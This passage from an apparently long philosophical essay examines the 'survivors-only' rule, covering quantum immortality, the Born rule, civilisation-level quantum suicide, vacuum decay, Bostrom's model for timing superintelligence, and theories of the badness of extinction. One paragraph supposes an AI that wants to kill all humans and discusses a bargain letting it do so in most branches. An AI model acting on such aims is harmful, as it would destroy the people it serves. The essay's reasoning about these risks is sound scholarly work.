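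O'Brien says that Wallace does not claim to have a knock-down argument against expecting to survive, and Wallace's 2012 book supports this. Wallace is firmly on the mortalist side and says that the reasons for expecting survival do not stand up to close inspection, but he concedes that death is philosophically complicated and that his objections "fall short of being a knock-down refutation".

### The Deutsch–Wallace derivation

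The Born rule treats squared amplitudes as probabilities. Believers in many worlds have to explain why these weights should matter to someone who knows that every result will occur. David Deutsch proposed an answer in 1999, and Wallace developed it. Wallace's *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009) describes a person who can bet five dollars on the spin of a particle. To decide whether to bet, he has to weigh the benefit to his future selves in the "up" branches against the cost to those in the "down" branches. Wallace argues that if the bettor knows quantum mechanics and weighs them by anything other than the Born rule, he violates some principle of rationality.

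The derivation assumes, among other things, that a rational person:

- ranks the available acts consistently, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C;
- makes plans that agree with what her future selves will want, which Wallace calls diachronic consistency;
- is indifferent between two acts that produce the same physical state;
- does not care about branching for its own sake, if all the resulting successors are in the same circumstances.

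In *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*, Wallace defends the last assumption. Branches have no sharp boundaries, so their number depends on how much interference between them one is willing to ignore. Someone who cared about the number of branches would therefore have no definite number to use.

The simplest case is a spin measurement with two results of equal weight, "up" and "down". One bet pays a prize on "up", and another pays the same prize on "down". If someone erases the record of the spin after paying out, both bets leave the same physical state, in which the person has won in branches with half the weight and lost in the rest. The person must therefore be indifferent between the bets, so results of equal weight count equally.

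Now suppose the branch with the prize has a weight of 2/3 and the branch without it has a weight of 1/3. A further measurement can split the winning branch into two, each with a weight of 1/3 and each containing the prize. The person does not care about the extra split, so she can treat the bet as three equal branches with a prize in two of them. She must therefore give the winning result twice as much importance as the losing one. The same method works for other fractions, and an assumption of continuity extends it to every weight.

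### Whether the derivation covers death

Wallace thinks this reasoning also applies to life and death. If a person prefers certain life to certain death, he says, she must also prefer living in the high-weight branches and dying in the low-weight ones to the reverse. She could not be indifferent between dying in a branch with a weight of 0.1 and dying in one with a weight of 0.9.

O'Brien argues that the proof "begins too late" to settle this, because his immortalist has already left oblivion out of her calculation. That avoids Wallace's conclusion, but she then cannot use the calculation to explain why certain death would be worse than a happy life. If she thinks it would be worse, she must be ranking death on other grounds. Wallace's argument then applies to her whole set of preferences, unless she rejects one of his assumptions.

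An immortalist could reject diachronic consistency in cases like this. O'Brien thinks it is unclear what consistency requires after an instant death, because no future self exists in the deadly branch to object to the plan. Other philosophers doubt the assumption of consistency even when nobody dies, because people often have concerns they know their later selves will not share. Wallace grants that an isolated inconsistency might not be irrational, but argues that nobody could act in a branching world if such inconsistencies were widespread.

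The philosopher Tim Maudlin has criticised Wallace's assumptions for a different reason. He describes a student who wants to study both physics and history full-time, and who uses a quantum coin so that one successor studies physics and the other studies history. On Wallace's assumptions, she cannot prefer the coin to choosing her preferred subject. If physics is worth 100 to her and history 90, the coin is worth 95, so she should choose physics. Maudlin thinks this leaves out people who care how things go across all the branches. O'Brien doubts that the student should be satisfied with the coin, since each successor would still miss out on a subject. But he sees the dispute as a further reason not to add a principle against immortalism, because Wallace's assumptions are already controversial.

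Deutsch says the immortalist is the one who needs an extra assumption, that people should ignore the histories in which they are absent. He guesses that this assumption is false. Lev Vaidman, another supporter of many worlds, admits that the usual rule is harder to establish for an instant death, but he thinks it is natural to apply the rule there too once it has been justified in so many other situations.

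### Facts and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether reality branches and whether a lifeless branch exists. The parties also disagree about whether there is any further fact about which successor is the same person.

People can also be mistaken about how much of their future will survive the experiment. *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* reports discussions with many advocates of the deadly experiment and concludes that, in every case, they wanted more weight and did not expect to lose any. Such advocates are mistaken about the physics and should give up the experiment once corrected.

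But someone could know all this and still not care about the lost weight. The same paper treats that as a matter of what a person wants. On the many-worlds view, a person who knows the set-up and the physics is certain about what will happen, so she chooses the overall result she likes best. The author expects most believers to care about their successors in proportion to weight, but he attributes this to desires that evolution has made common. Carroll describes a more unusual preference. Someone who cares only about equality might refuse an experiment that greatly benefits everyone in one branch and slightly benefits everyone in the other. Carroll does not share that concern but accepts that a person could have it.

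A mortalist who calls the immortalist irrational would have to say that some values are objectively required, which O'Brien thinks is hard to reconcile with Carroll's spare view of reality. A mortalist could object that immortalists will more often die for trivial gains, and so fail to achieve their own goals. O'Brien answers that this assumes they want to survive in as many branches as possible, when they may want only to survive in at least one.

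## When all observers would die at once

Bruce has heard believers in many worlds say that they wouldn't try Tegmark's experiment because they would not like to think of their wives and children left poor and grieving. He calls such excuses "disturbingly weak", because they give someone with no dependents no reason to refuse. The excuse also fails if the device kills everyone at once, since no one is left to grieve in the branches where it kills.

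Bruce takes this to an absurd conclusion. He imagines all six billion people on Earth wearing skullcaps that monitor their brain waves. The networked caps painlessly destroy the planet as soon as one person is unhappy, so any survivors are always happy. Suppose each person independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of becoming unhappy in any second. The chance that all six billion stay happy for a second is then about 0.25%, and the chance that they last a minute is about one in 10^156. The scheme would still score extremely well under the survivors-only rule.

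### What the absence of mourners changes

Turchin's example of a mother who needs money for her child's treatment shows how much a decision can depend on the grief of those left behind. She has a 10% chance of winning the money in a lottery that kills her if she loses. Suppose she values life with her child at 100 if the child is treated and 40 if not, and values leaving the child untreated and motherless at −50. The lottery then scores 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−50) = −35, which is less than the 40 she gets by staying out, so she should not enter.

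Suppose that losing kills the child as well. Nobody remains to suffer, so she might value the deadly branches at 0. The lottery then scores 10, still less than the 40 she gets by staying out. It scores 100 only if she leaves those branches out of the calculation. The absence of a bereaved child is a reason to raise the score from −35 to 10, but not to 100. Under the survivors-only rule, she should refuse the lottery if losing kills only her, but enter it if losing also kills her child.

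### Almond's civilisation-level version

Turchin describes a "universal problem solver", a computer connected to a bomb that kills its user unless a desired condition comes about. The user survives only in branches where the condition holds. But if many people use such devices separately, each with a 10% chance of success, a survivor should expect about 90% of the other users to be dead.

Paul Almond proposed a way to avoid this problem in a 2008 essay, "Civilization-Level Quantum Suicide". In Turchin's account, a whole civilisation plays Russian roulette in the hope of getting a result it needs. Because one result decides everyone's fate, either all the members live or all die in each branch, so no survivor loses anyone.

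A submarine crew, to use Turchin's example, is already in a similar position, because the submarine's collapse would probably kill everybody on board. A crew member who is sure to survive can expect the rest of the crew to survive too. A pandemic or an asteroid impact does not link people's deaths so closely, so someone who survives one might be alone, and Turchin doubts that she could restart civilisation.

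A civilisation whose members would all die together still risks surviving in ruins, just as a single person does. Turchin's own worry is that advanced civilisations may run many simulations of earlier ones, so a civilisation that loses most of its ordinary future in a gamble could find itself in a simulation with a hostile operator.

Turchin nevertheless applies Almond's idea to an AI that wants to kill all humans, for example to use their atoms. People might offer it a deal in which it has a 99% chance of instantly killing everyone and a 1% chance of fully preserving humanity. He thinks this would satisfy both sides, because the AI would get 99% of the expected benefit of killing humans and humanity would still survive in some branch. But the deal would satisfy only people who want at least one surviving branch. Those who count every branch by weight would be giving up 99% of humanity's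 future.

### Why no other civilisations are visible

Almond also suggested that his idea might explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe. *Another possible resolution of the Fermi paradox*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar proposal, in which every advanced civilisation becomes convinced that many worlds is true. Each civilisation then discovers a process that has a very small chance of bringing it enormous resources and will otherwise destroy it. Its members expect to experience only success, so they start the process.

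An outside observer will almost certainly see the civilisation vanish. If two civilisations do this independently, and each succeeds with a weight of one in a million, the members of either one will find the other still there in only a millionth of the branches where they themselves survive.

One reply is that some people would refuse and stay behind. They would see every attempt end in death and might eventually decide that the theory behind it was wrong. The proposer answers that these cautious people might stop expanding and hide, which would make them hard to detect. Otherwise, the process would have to destroy an area so large that nobody could opt out, and a critic thinks humans could see that from far away.

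The same critic thinks many rational beings would try to make the process safer before using it, since a 10% chance of success is much better than one in a million. Here the critic assumes that the weight of the surviving branches matters. The survivors-only rule gives no reason to improve the odds if success would be equally good at either probability.

Turchin thinks Almond's explanation is probably wrong because it requires every civilisation to take the gamble. The choice is so risky that some would surely refuse, and those civilisations would remain visible.

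### Vacuum decay

Almond's proposal needs an event that kills everyone before anyone can notice. Vacuum decay, which O'Brien gives as an example of death without delay, comes closest. Physicists have known since at least the 1970s that space might be metastable, meaning stable only for a time. If it is, a random quantum fluctuation could start the decay as a small bubble. According to *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future*, a very advanced civilisation might also accidentally set it off in a high-energy experiment.

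The physicist Don Page writes in *Is Our Universe Decaying at an Astronomical Rate?* (2006) that the bubble's thin wall would probably destroy people before any pain signal reached their brains, and that it would leave no grieving survivors. A bubble that started on Earth would cross the planet in about 0.04 seconds, so people on the far side would outlive those where it started by only that long. A colony on Mars would last about three to 22 minutes longer.

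Page argues that the universe may be decaying quite fast on a cosmic timescale. If it lasted too long, random fluctuations would produce so many short-lived observers with disordered experiences that orderly experiences like ours would be extremely unusual. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) puts the resulting risk of destruction at more than one in a hundred billion per year. For a population of seven billion, Page calculates at least seven expected deaths per century. Because the decay would kill everyone at once, this figure represents about a one-in-a-billion chance per century that all seven billion die.

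Page admits that his argument leaves some coincidences unexplained and that other physicists avoid its conclusion, but the comparison is useful even if he is wrong. Seven separate deaths per century and a one-in-a-billion chance of seven billion deaths have the same expected toll, but the survivors-only rule counts the separate deaths and ignores the shared risk.

Page says that if many worlds is true, some observers will survive to any given date, but the total weight of their branches will shrink towards zero. Observers can survive in some branches because quantum chance determines when a bubble forms. It does not determine whether space can decay at all, and Miller and Turchin list vacuum decay among the dangers that are the same for every civilisation.

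Even vacuum decay might not kill everyone in a civilisation that had spread far enough. *Surviving in a Metastable de Sitter Space-Time* (2015) points out that space is expanding so fast that a bubble travelling at the speed of light could never fill all of it. A single bubble therefore could not destroy every settlement if they were far enough apart. A bubble that arrived when the civilisation was only starting to spread would most likely destroy them all.

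### The fusion-reactor story

In *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, O'Brien tells a story about deadly fusion reactors that uses vacuum decay to remove several distractions from the one-person experiment. He follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's advice to change the details of a thought experiment and see which affect people's reactions. The danger in the story is a side effect of a very useful technology, so nobody wants to die to test a theory. Death is instant, and nobody is left to grieve or deal with the aftermath.

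Physicists in the story discover the danger after people have survived it for more than twenty years, although under the new theory everyone should have died within minutes. Even if people had a 50% chance of surviving each five minutes, their chance of surviving for twenty years would be about one in 10^633,000. Some physicists conclude that the theory must be wrong. They use Papineau's argument that a person's own survival is no more likely if many worlds is true. Others follow Tegmark and say that many worlds explains why there are survivors. Nobody finds a better theory, and Tegmark's side eventually wins.

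This settles how the physicists explain the past, but not what people should expect next. Among those who still count every branch, some want to shut the reactors down immediately, despite the famine this would cause, and others want to phase them out gradually. Critics call the phase-out inconsistent, because every hour of delay almost certainly destroys the Earth and, eventually, everything the bubble can reach. At first, most of the public does not believe the physicists, and nobody acts without agreement. Once people accept the science, they treat the few who are still worried as fanatics.

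O'Brien thinks that if Carroll is right, people in this position should be terrified, at least if they are disposed to fear imminent death. But unlike a terminally ill patient, who sees death getting closer, these people have spent decades expecting to die within minutes. He takes their eventual calm as support for the immortalist attitude.

A critic might object that the people in the story are freak observers, misled by their unusual experience. O'Brien answers that we may be the ones with poor evidence, since we have never lived through anything similar. Another objection is that they have normalcy bias, a tendency to assume that things will go on as usual. O'Brien accepts that this may explain their behaviour, but says their behaviour can still show which attitude people are able to live by.

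The story does not isolate that attitude, because O'Brien also makes shutting down the reactors extremely harmful. People might keep them running because they fear famine, not because they think the deadly branches don't matter. A clearer test would offer them a safe and equally good source of energy at a slightly higher price. Under the survivors-only rule, they should keep the deadly reactors to save money, but O'Brien gives no reason to think that they would.

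Page's view also suggests that the physicists in the story are too quick to keep their theory. He thinks people who found themselves alive very late in a decaying universe would have good statistical grounds to doubt that it was decaying so fast. Turchin mentions a similar puzzle about whether technical failures at CERN's particle collider have saved the world.

### Who else has something to lose

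A scientist's colleagues can finish her work after she dies, unless they die too. If everyone dies, nobody is left to complete a half-built cathedral or take over a parent's business either. So although everyone dying at once leaves nobody to grieve, it defeats more of people's wishes for the world after their deaths. O'Brien's argument concerns only a person's own experience, so it does not cover these wishes. They still count in a decision about a whole civilisation, as do any future generations whose loss matters.

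In the LessWrong discussion, one participant cites life insurance and medals for valour as evidence that people care about worlds without them. Life insurance is weaker evidence here, because it benefits survivors and extinction leaves none. In another of the participant's examples, which does not depend on survivors' grief, a powerful being offers to give your friend a wonderful life in return for ending yours. If you gave your own death no weight, you would accept for your friend's sake. If you refuse, you give your death a negative value, and you can do the same when everyone would die.

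Animals complicate the idea that an outcome has no observers. A disease that killed only humans would spare many animals that have experiences. If some of them can notice their situation, they are observers and the outcome counts under the rule; otherwise, whatever they go on to feel is left out. Vacuum decay would avoid this problem because it would kill the animals too, but they would have received little of the benefit for which people took the risk.

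Other civilisations raise a more serious difficulty. If one exists a hundred light-years away, a bubble from Earth will take at least a century to reach it, so its members will still be alive in the deadly branch long after every human is dead. If a civilisation is far enough away, the expansion of space will prevent the bubble from ever reaching it. Observers would remain in either case, so the survivors-only rule, taken literally, could not exclude human extinction. Its supporters could count only human observers, but they would then have to explain why the absence of humans matters when other observers are still there.

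Someone who tries Tegmark's experiment alone risks her own life on her own beliefs, but a civilisation-level device also kills people who reject the argument. The proposer in the LessWrong discussion suggests that a minority might choose to join in to avoid watching the others die and living on with exhausted resources, but that would not help anyone who still refused.

O'Brien's own position makes this harder to justify. He suspects that there is no fact about who is right, and if so, an immortalist cannot tell a doubter that she is mistaken to care about the deadly branches. By the doubter's own values, she would lose almost all of her future for a benefit she might not want. She could not complain after the device killed her, but she can object before anyone switches it on, just as people can object to a risk from AI that they have not agreed to take.

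## The argument that extinction leaves no one worse off

The survivors-only rule also has an ethical defence that does not rely on physics. If everyone dies, nobody remains to suffer or regret the choice, so extinction may seem bad for no one.

### Epicurus and Nagel

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued about 2,300 years ago that death is nothing to us. He thought that good and bad consist in what people feel, and the dead feel nothing. As long as we exist, death has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist, so there is never a time when it harms us. This argument is about being dead. Dying can be painful and frightening, so the argument suits an instant catastrophe much better than a slow one.

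The American philosopher Thomas Nagel replied in his essay "Death" (1970) that death is bad because of what it takes away. How bad it is for a woman to die at 40 depends on the life she would otherwise have had. If she would have had another 40 good years, she has lost them, even though she is not there to notice. Nagel points out that living people also suffer misfortunes they never feel. A man's friends may betray and mock him without his ever finding out. A brain injury may leave an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented infant, and most people would pity him although he has no complaint.

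Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, asked why anyone should mind not existing after death when nobody minds not having existed before birth. Nagel answered that a woman who dies at 40 could have lived longer but could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born much earlier would have been somebody else. Her early death therefore deprives her of years she could have had, while not being born earlier does not.

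Even if Epicurus is right, extinction would only have a value of zero, which is no reason to leave it out of the decision. An Epicurean could go further and say that nobody can compare a life with its absence, so extinction has no value, not even zero. But then she must say the same about every other death. If dying at 40 isn't bad for someone, a drug that keeps them alive until 80 doesn't protect them from anything bad. Longer lives are the main benefit that advocates of fast AI development promise in this debate, so an Epicurean who ignores the danger must also ignore most of the promised benefit. If she replies that the extra years would be good to have, she is comparing life with its absence, as Nagel does.

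### People who are never born

Extinction also prevents future people from being born. Nagel's reply does not cover them, because someone who never exists has no life to lose. Whether their absence matters depends on how one values outcomes. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. On a total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of all the well-being in it. On an average view, it is that sum divided by the number of people who ever live.

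Imagine a world with no past, whose ten inhabitants are all 40 years old and would live to 80. If they survive, another 90 people will be born later. Each year of life is worth one unit. The effect of killing the ten now depends on the view and on how long the later people would have lived:

| View | Later people would live 80 years | Later people would live 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | Loss of 400 | Loss of 400 |
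| Total | Loss of 7,600 | Loss of 3,100 |
| Average | Loss of 40 per person | Gain of 5 per person |

The person-affecting view counts only the 40 years that each of the ten people loses. The total view also counts the lives of the other 90. The average view gives the strangest result. If the later people would have had short lives, the average would be 35 with them and 40 without them, so extinction counts as an improvement even though it kills ten people and prevents 90 lives that would have been worth living.

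A different kind of averaging comes very close to the survivors-only rule. Suppose someone pools the people born after the decision across all possible outcomes and cares only about their average well-being. Extinction adds nobody to the pool, so it doesn't affect the average. But the pool also excludes everyone the catastrophe kills, and if they were included, the years they lose would count too.

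Philosophers who disagree about whether it is bad if future people are never born can still agree that it would be bad if an AI killed everyone. The 19th-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable. Jan Narveson, who takes a person-affecting view, sees nothing bad in such a refusal, because nobody would lose anything by it. But an AI catastrophe would cut short more than eight billion lives, which is bad on either view. Even David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if humans no longer existed, objects to bringing this about by killing, and would accept extinction only if it came about because people stopped having children.

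Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end human history. On a person-affecting view, the deaths of the last 1% matter about as much as the deaths of any other 1%.

Someone who holds a person-affecting view can find nothing bad in an AI catastrophe only if they also accept Epicurus's view of death and the catastrophe kills everyone painlessly and without warning.

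### Bostrom's surgery

A person-affecting view can still justify very large risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared human goals could cure most of what kills them. Bostrom is known for stressing the loss of future generations, but here he counts only people already alive. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, including anthropic reasoning, so the paper does not rely on quantum branching.

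He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. At a constant yearly risk, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, or about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if

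(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true as long as x is below about 97%.

The catastrophe is in this sum. It gives each person no further years, so its full contribution is x × 0. At a risk of 97%, launching gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 without it. At 98% it gives 28 years, and the model advises against it. Under the survivors-only rule, launching would score 1,400 at either risk, or at 99.99%. Bostrom's threshold is high because he assumes an enormous prize, and it falls sharply when the prize is smaller. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these limits on acceptable risk:

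| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Bostrom adds in a footnote that x could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. His calculation therefore gives the same average, 42 years, for a 97% chance that everyone dies and for the certain death of 97% of people. The survivors-only rule also gives 42 years for the certain deaths, because they leave survivors, but it gives 1,400 for the gamble. On a total view, the certain deaths would be better than the gamble, because the remaining 3% could have descendants. Many people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has a reason to think the gamble is worse still.

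### How long to wait

Bostrom does not recommend launching at a risk of 97%. In the rest of the paper he asks how long people should wait while researchers make AI safer. Let m0 be the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40) and m1 the risk after a success (1/1,400). The chance of catastrophe starts at p0 and shrinks at a continuous rate r. If the launch happens after t years, the expected remaining life is

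E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) ÷ m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t)) ÷ m1

The first part is the time people can expect to live while they wait. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. Waiting improves the chance that the launch goes well, but more people die before it.

In the model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + r). If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, that level is about 19%. A project that starts with a 50% risk should then wait 9.4 years, one that starts with 20% should wait about eight months, and one that starts with 5% should launch at once. If the risk starts at 99% and never falls, the project should never launch.

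Without the term for catastrophe, this formula would give no reason to wait. Safety research would have no value, and it would always be best to launch immediately.

Other assumptions change the wait. In the case that starts at 50%, valuing each future year 3% less than the one before lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because most of the benefit lies far in the future. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to 6.7 years. It rises again to 8.4 years for people who value extra years less the more they already have. Bostrom thinks most people do this to some extent, since few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

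He also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they could turn into a superintelligence, because they can then study that system directly. In his models, it is therefore often best to reach that point quickly and then pause, usually for months or a few years, before full deployment. The best launch date is generally earlier for the old and the sick than for the young and healthy, since they have less time left to live.

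Economists and philosophers had built similar models before. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It also warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk. A decision-maker who counts fewer people has less to lose from extinction, but the loss doesn't disappear in either model.

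### What Bostrom's critics say

Most of the objections concern what Bostrom leaves out of the value of a future. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one participant credits Jan Kulveit with the fairest criticism, that the paper combines a person-affecting view with a crude measure of welfare. People alive today want more than good years for themselves. They may want their children to have happy lives, or want the world not to end. A person-affecting view can count these wishes because living people can hold them now. If the wish for humanity to continue is part of a living person's interests, extinction is worse for her than the loss of her own years alone.

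Bostrom accepts that people have such wishes. In the paper, he argues that the wish for one's children to do well favours a later launch, while concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He would leave the wish that the world not end for a separate analysis. He says that the person-affecting view is not the one he would endorse all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and so is worth studying on its own.

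Another participant compares the paper's starting point to advising someone who does not want to die and does not care whom he kills to avoid it. Others object that person-affecting views are a sincere and common form of altruism. Bostrom adds that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may exist later, and often leave later generations in debt. The critic agrees that governments favour the living but thinks this is very different from indifference to extinction. Rules on nuclear waste, for example, are meant to protect people for hundreds of years.

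The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes a similar complaint about preferences. He cares about future generations, but Bostrom's section on concern for others covers only people alive now. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. An advocate of the model could reply that people misjudge what is good for them, but Haggstrom calls this paternalism. He also faults Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He thinks developers should get a solid majority of the world's population to agree before they build superintelligence.

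Whether people have consented to a risk of extinction is a separate question from how bad extinction would be. A patient can refuse surgery that would raise her life expectancy, and a surgeon who operates anyway wrongs her even if the operation succeeds. Bostrom's comparison of building powerful AI to surgery therefore raises the question of who has agreed to the risk.

Another criticism in the LessWrong discussion is that AI might do something worse than kill people. If a few people controlled a superintelligence, they could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's simple model omits this possibility because its only outcomes are a long, good life and immediate death.

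Other participants ask why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Bostrom replies that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would make a longer wait better for people alive today. In the paper, he considers a case where the ordinary risk of death falls to 1 in 1,400 a year before the launch. People who do not discount the future heavily should then wait much longer if the danger from AI is still high, because they would have more years of life to lose to extinction.

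### Decker on the timing of deaths

Decker's blog essay *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026) comes closer to Epicurus, arguing that extinction merely rearranges deaths that were going to happen anyway. In his view, everyone alive today will die without advanced AI, because nothing else could plausibly prevent it. He would rather develop AI at a substantial risk of extinction than stop it entirely.

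Decker thinks of death as the end of experience. People fear it while they live, but they cannot care once it has happened. He compares it to sleep, asking whether he would notice if he died overnight and someone with the same memories and experience woke in his place. But someone wakes up in that example, and extinction leaves nobody to do so.

The deaths in an AI catastrophe would also come earlier. If an AI kills someone in five years who would have lived another 40, that person loses 35 years of life. Decker says he tries to maximise his own well-being, so he has a reason to mind the loss. A commenter on the essay similarly argues that if the people alive now are the standard, bringing their deaths forward is a very big deal.

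Extinction also kills the children who might otherwise have outlived their parents. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, models how the risks of individual death and of extinction each affect people's willingness to wait for future benefits. In the model, people who care about their descendants can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but they cannot make up for extinction this way. The risk of extinction therefore makes people more impatient in every case the paper considers. Decker gives no weight to descendants who do not yet exist, partly because even a small change in events would change who is born. This reason does not apply to children who are already alive.

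Despite his view of death, Decker does not apply the survivors-only rule. He gives non-existence a value of zero and accepts that some safety is worthwhile even for a person who cares only about herself. He also believes that people alive today would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Haggstrom expects most of them to refuse the levels of risk in Bostrom's tables, and neither offers survey evidence.

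### If AIs outlive humanity

Some opponents of delay within effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, accept that the far future matters but question whether an AI catastrophe would destroy it. Advocates of delay usually compare AI to an asteroid that would wipe out all complex life. They argue that if nearly all future value is at stake, even a small reduction in the risk is worth a long wait. The opponents reply that AIs which killed or displaced humanity could build their own civilisation, and that if these AIs were conscious, their lives might be as valuable as human lives. A utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible, whoever has it, cannot assume that the future would be worse without humans.

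Critics answer that nobody has shown that an AI civilisation would have comparable value. It might contain no experiences, or pursue goals that humans would find worthless. Opponents of delay reply that an AI civilisation could also be more valuable than a human one, and that preferring humans as such favours one species. Some critics accept that they favour one species and say they value human civilisation for its own sake.

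The argument makes extinction count for less, but its supporters still regard extinction as terrible for the people who die. They think it is sensible for someone alive today to favor speeding up AI if the risk of extinction is low, for example below 15%, and delaying it if the risk is above about 50%. The argument also gives no reason to ignore extinction when making decisions. If the AIs that inherit the world are observers, that world already counts under the survivors-only rule, and if they have no experiences, they cannot have the well-being that was supposed to make up for the loss of humanity.

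## What the rule does to a person's choices

Most decisions have no effect on whether humanity survives, and in many of them the survivors-only rule leads to the same choice as ordinary expected utility. Ignoring extinction doesn't change the choice when the options have the same chance of survival and the same value if everyone dies. That value includes everything that happens before extinction, so it can differ between two options even if both end in the same catastrophe.

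### Investment and reputation

Miller and Turchin's investor meets both conditions. He does not know whether the people who warn of an AI catastrophe are right. If they are right, AI will soon become very powerful, and a company like Microsoft will bring the highest returns in the unlikely event that humanity survives. If they are wrong, it may be because AI gets stuck at roughly human level in several important areas.

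Suppose he thinks AI is equally likely to become powerful or to stall, and that humanity has only a 2% chance of surviving powerful AI. An AI share will be worth 300 if AI becomes powerful and 90 if it stalls, while an ordinary share will be worth 100 either way. The AI share's average value is 195, but this includes gains that nobody will be alive to collect. Out of 100 equally likely outcomes, AI stalls in 50 and becomes powerful with survivors in only one. Averaged over those 51, the AI share is worth about 94, so he should buy the ordinary one. If he instead counts outcomes with no survivors as zero, the AI share averages 48 and the ordinary share 51, so he makes the same choice.

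Miller and Turchin also describe someone who will publicly support the warnings only if this improves her reputation with later generations. They will think those who gave the warnings were wise if humanity survived by obvious luck, and foolish if AI was never that dangerous. Suppose the odds are the same as before, and admiration is worth 100 to her and ridicule −10. Of the 51 chances, one brings admiration and 50 bring ridicule, so her average is (100 − 500) ÷ 51, or about −8, and she should keep quiet.

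She can leave out extinction here because no later generations would exist to judge her. But if she is famous enough for her support to bring about stricter safety laws, speaking out changes the chance of survival, and the rule ignores that effect, which may be the best reason to speak out. Extinction also matters to her choice if she cares what people think of her in the last years before a catastrophe.

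### Saving for retirement

The survivors-only rule can lead a person to save money she should spend. Suppose a worker can spend a bonus now, which is worth 60 to her, or save it for a more comfortable retirement, which is worth 100. There is a 50% chance that everyone will die before she retires. Spending is worth 60 whatever happens, but saving is worth nothing if she dies, so its expected value is 0.5 × 100 = 50 and she should spend the money. If she followed the rule, she would ignore the chance that everyone dies, compare 60 with 100, and save it.

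The rule fails the harmlessness test because the worker pays for her pension in every outcome, including those in which she never receives it. In those outcomes, spending is worth 60 and saving is worth nothing. The investor, by contrast, had already decided to invest, so he gave up the same amount of present spending whichever share he bought.

Under the survivors-only rule, a person saves too much for retirement, and the excess grows with her risk of dying before then. Suppose she divides a fixed sum between now and retirement, earns no interest, and gains the same amount of utility each time her spending doubles. If s is her chance of living to retire, then under ordinary expected utility she should save s ÷ (1 + s) of the money. This is half if she is sure to survive, a third if s is 50%, and about 9% if s is 10%. Under the survivors-only rule, she saves half in every case.

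The rule would still favor the pension over the bonus if a defender counted the present in all outcomes and rescaled only the years after the danger. The bonus would still be worth 60 now, and the pension would still count for its full 100.

A believer in quantum immortality might accept the advice to save for retirement, because she expects to find herself retired. One commenter on Miller and Turchin's essay compares this belief to hearing from a reliable genie that one will be immortal. A worker with such a guarantee would be right to save, because it would rule out the outcomes in which she dies first. Without it, half of her possible futures, by weight, still end before she retires, and in those she gave up spending for no benefit.

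### A coin toss that changes the ranking

The rule also leads to strange choices when an earlier chance event affects who survives. Let L be a future in which humanity certainly survives and life is worth 100. Let K be a gamble with a 10% chance of L and a 90% chance that everyone dies. The rule gives both a score of 100, so a person who follows it is indifferent between them.

Now suppose she is choosing between two plans, and the outcome of each depends on a fair coin. If it lands heads, humanity survives with a future worth 0 under either plan. If it lands tails, she gets L under one plan and K under the other.

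| Plan | Survival worth 0 | Survival worth 100 | Extinction | Score under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L on tails | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50 |
| K on tails | 50% | 5% | 45% | 5 ÷ 0.55 = 9.1 |

She is no longer indifferent, which violates the independence axiom, one of the four assumptions from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility theory. According to the axiom, a person who is indifferent between two gambles must stay indifferent if she mixes each with a third in the same proportion. If she prefers one of the two, she must still prefer it after the mixing.

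Her ranking changes because the rule averages over all survivors together. Under K, only one eleventh of the survivors are on tails, so the average mostly reflects the heads outcome.

If heads leads to a future worth 200 instead, her preference reverses. The plan with L scores 150, and the plan with K scores (0.05 × 100 + 0.5 × 200) ÷ 0.55, or about 191. She now wants a 90% chance of extinction on tails, because extinction removes outcomes that would lower the average. L and K have not changed. Someone who used the rule to decide whether to build a dangerous AI system might therefore have to consider how well things would have gone if some unrelated event, such as an election, had turned out differently.

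### Changing her mind after the toss

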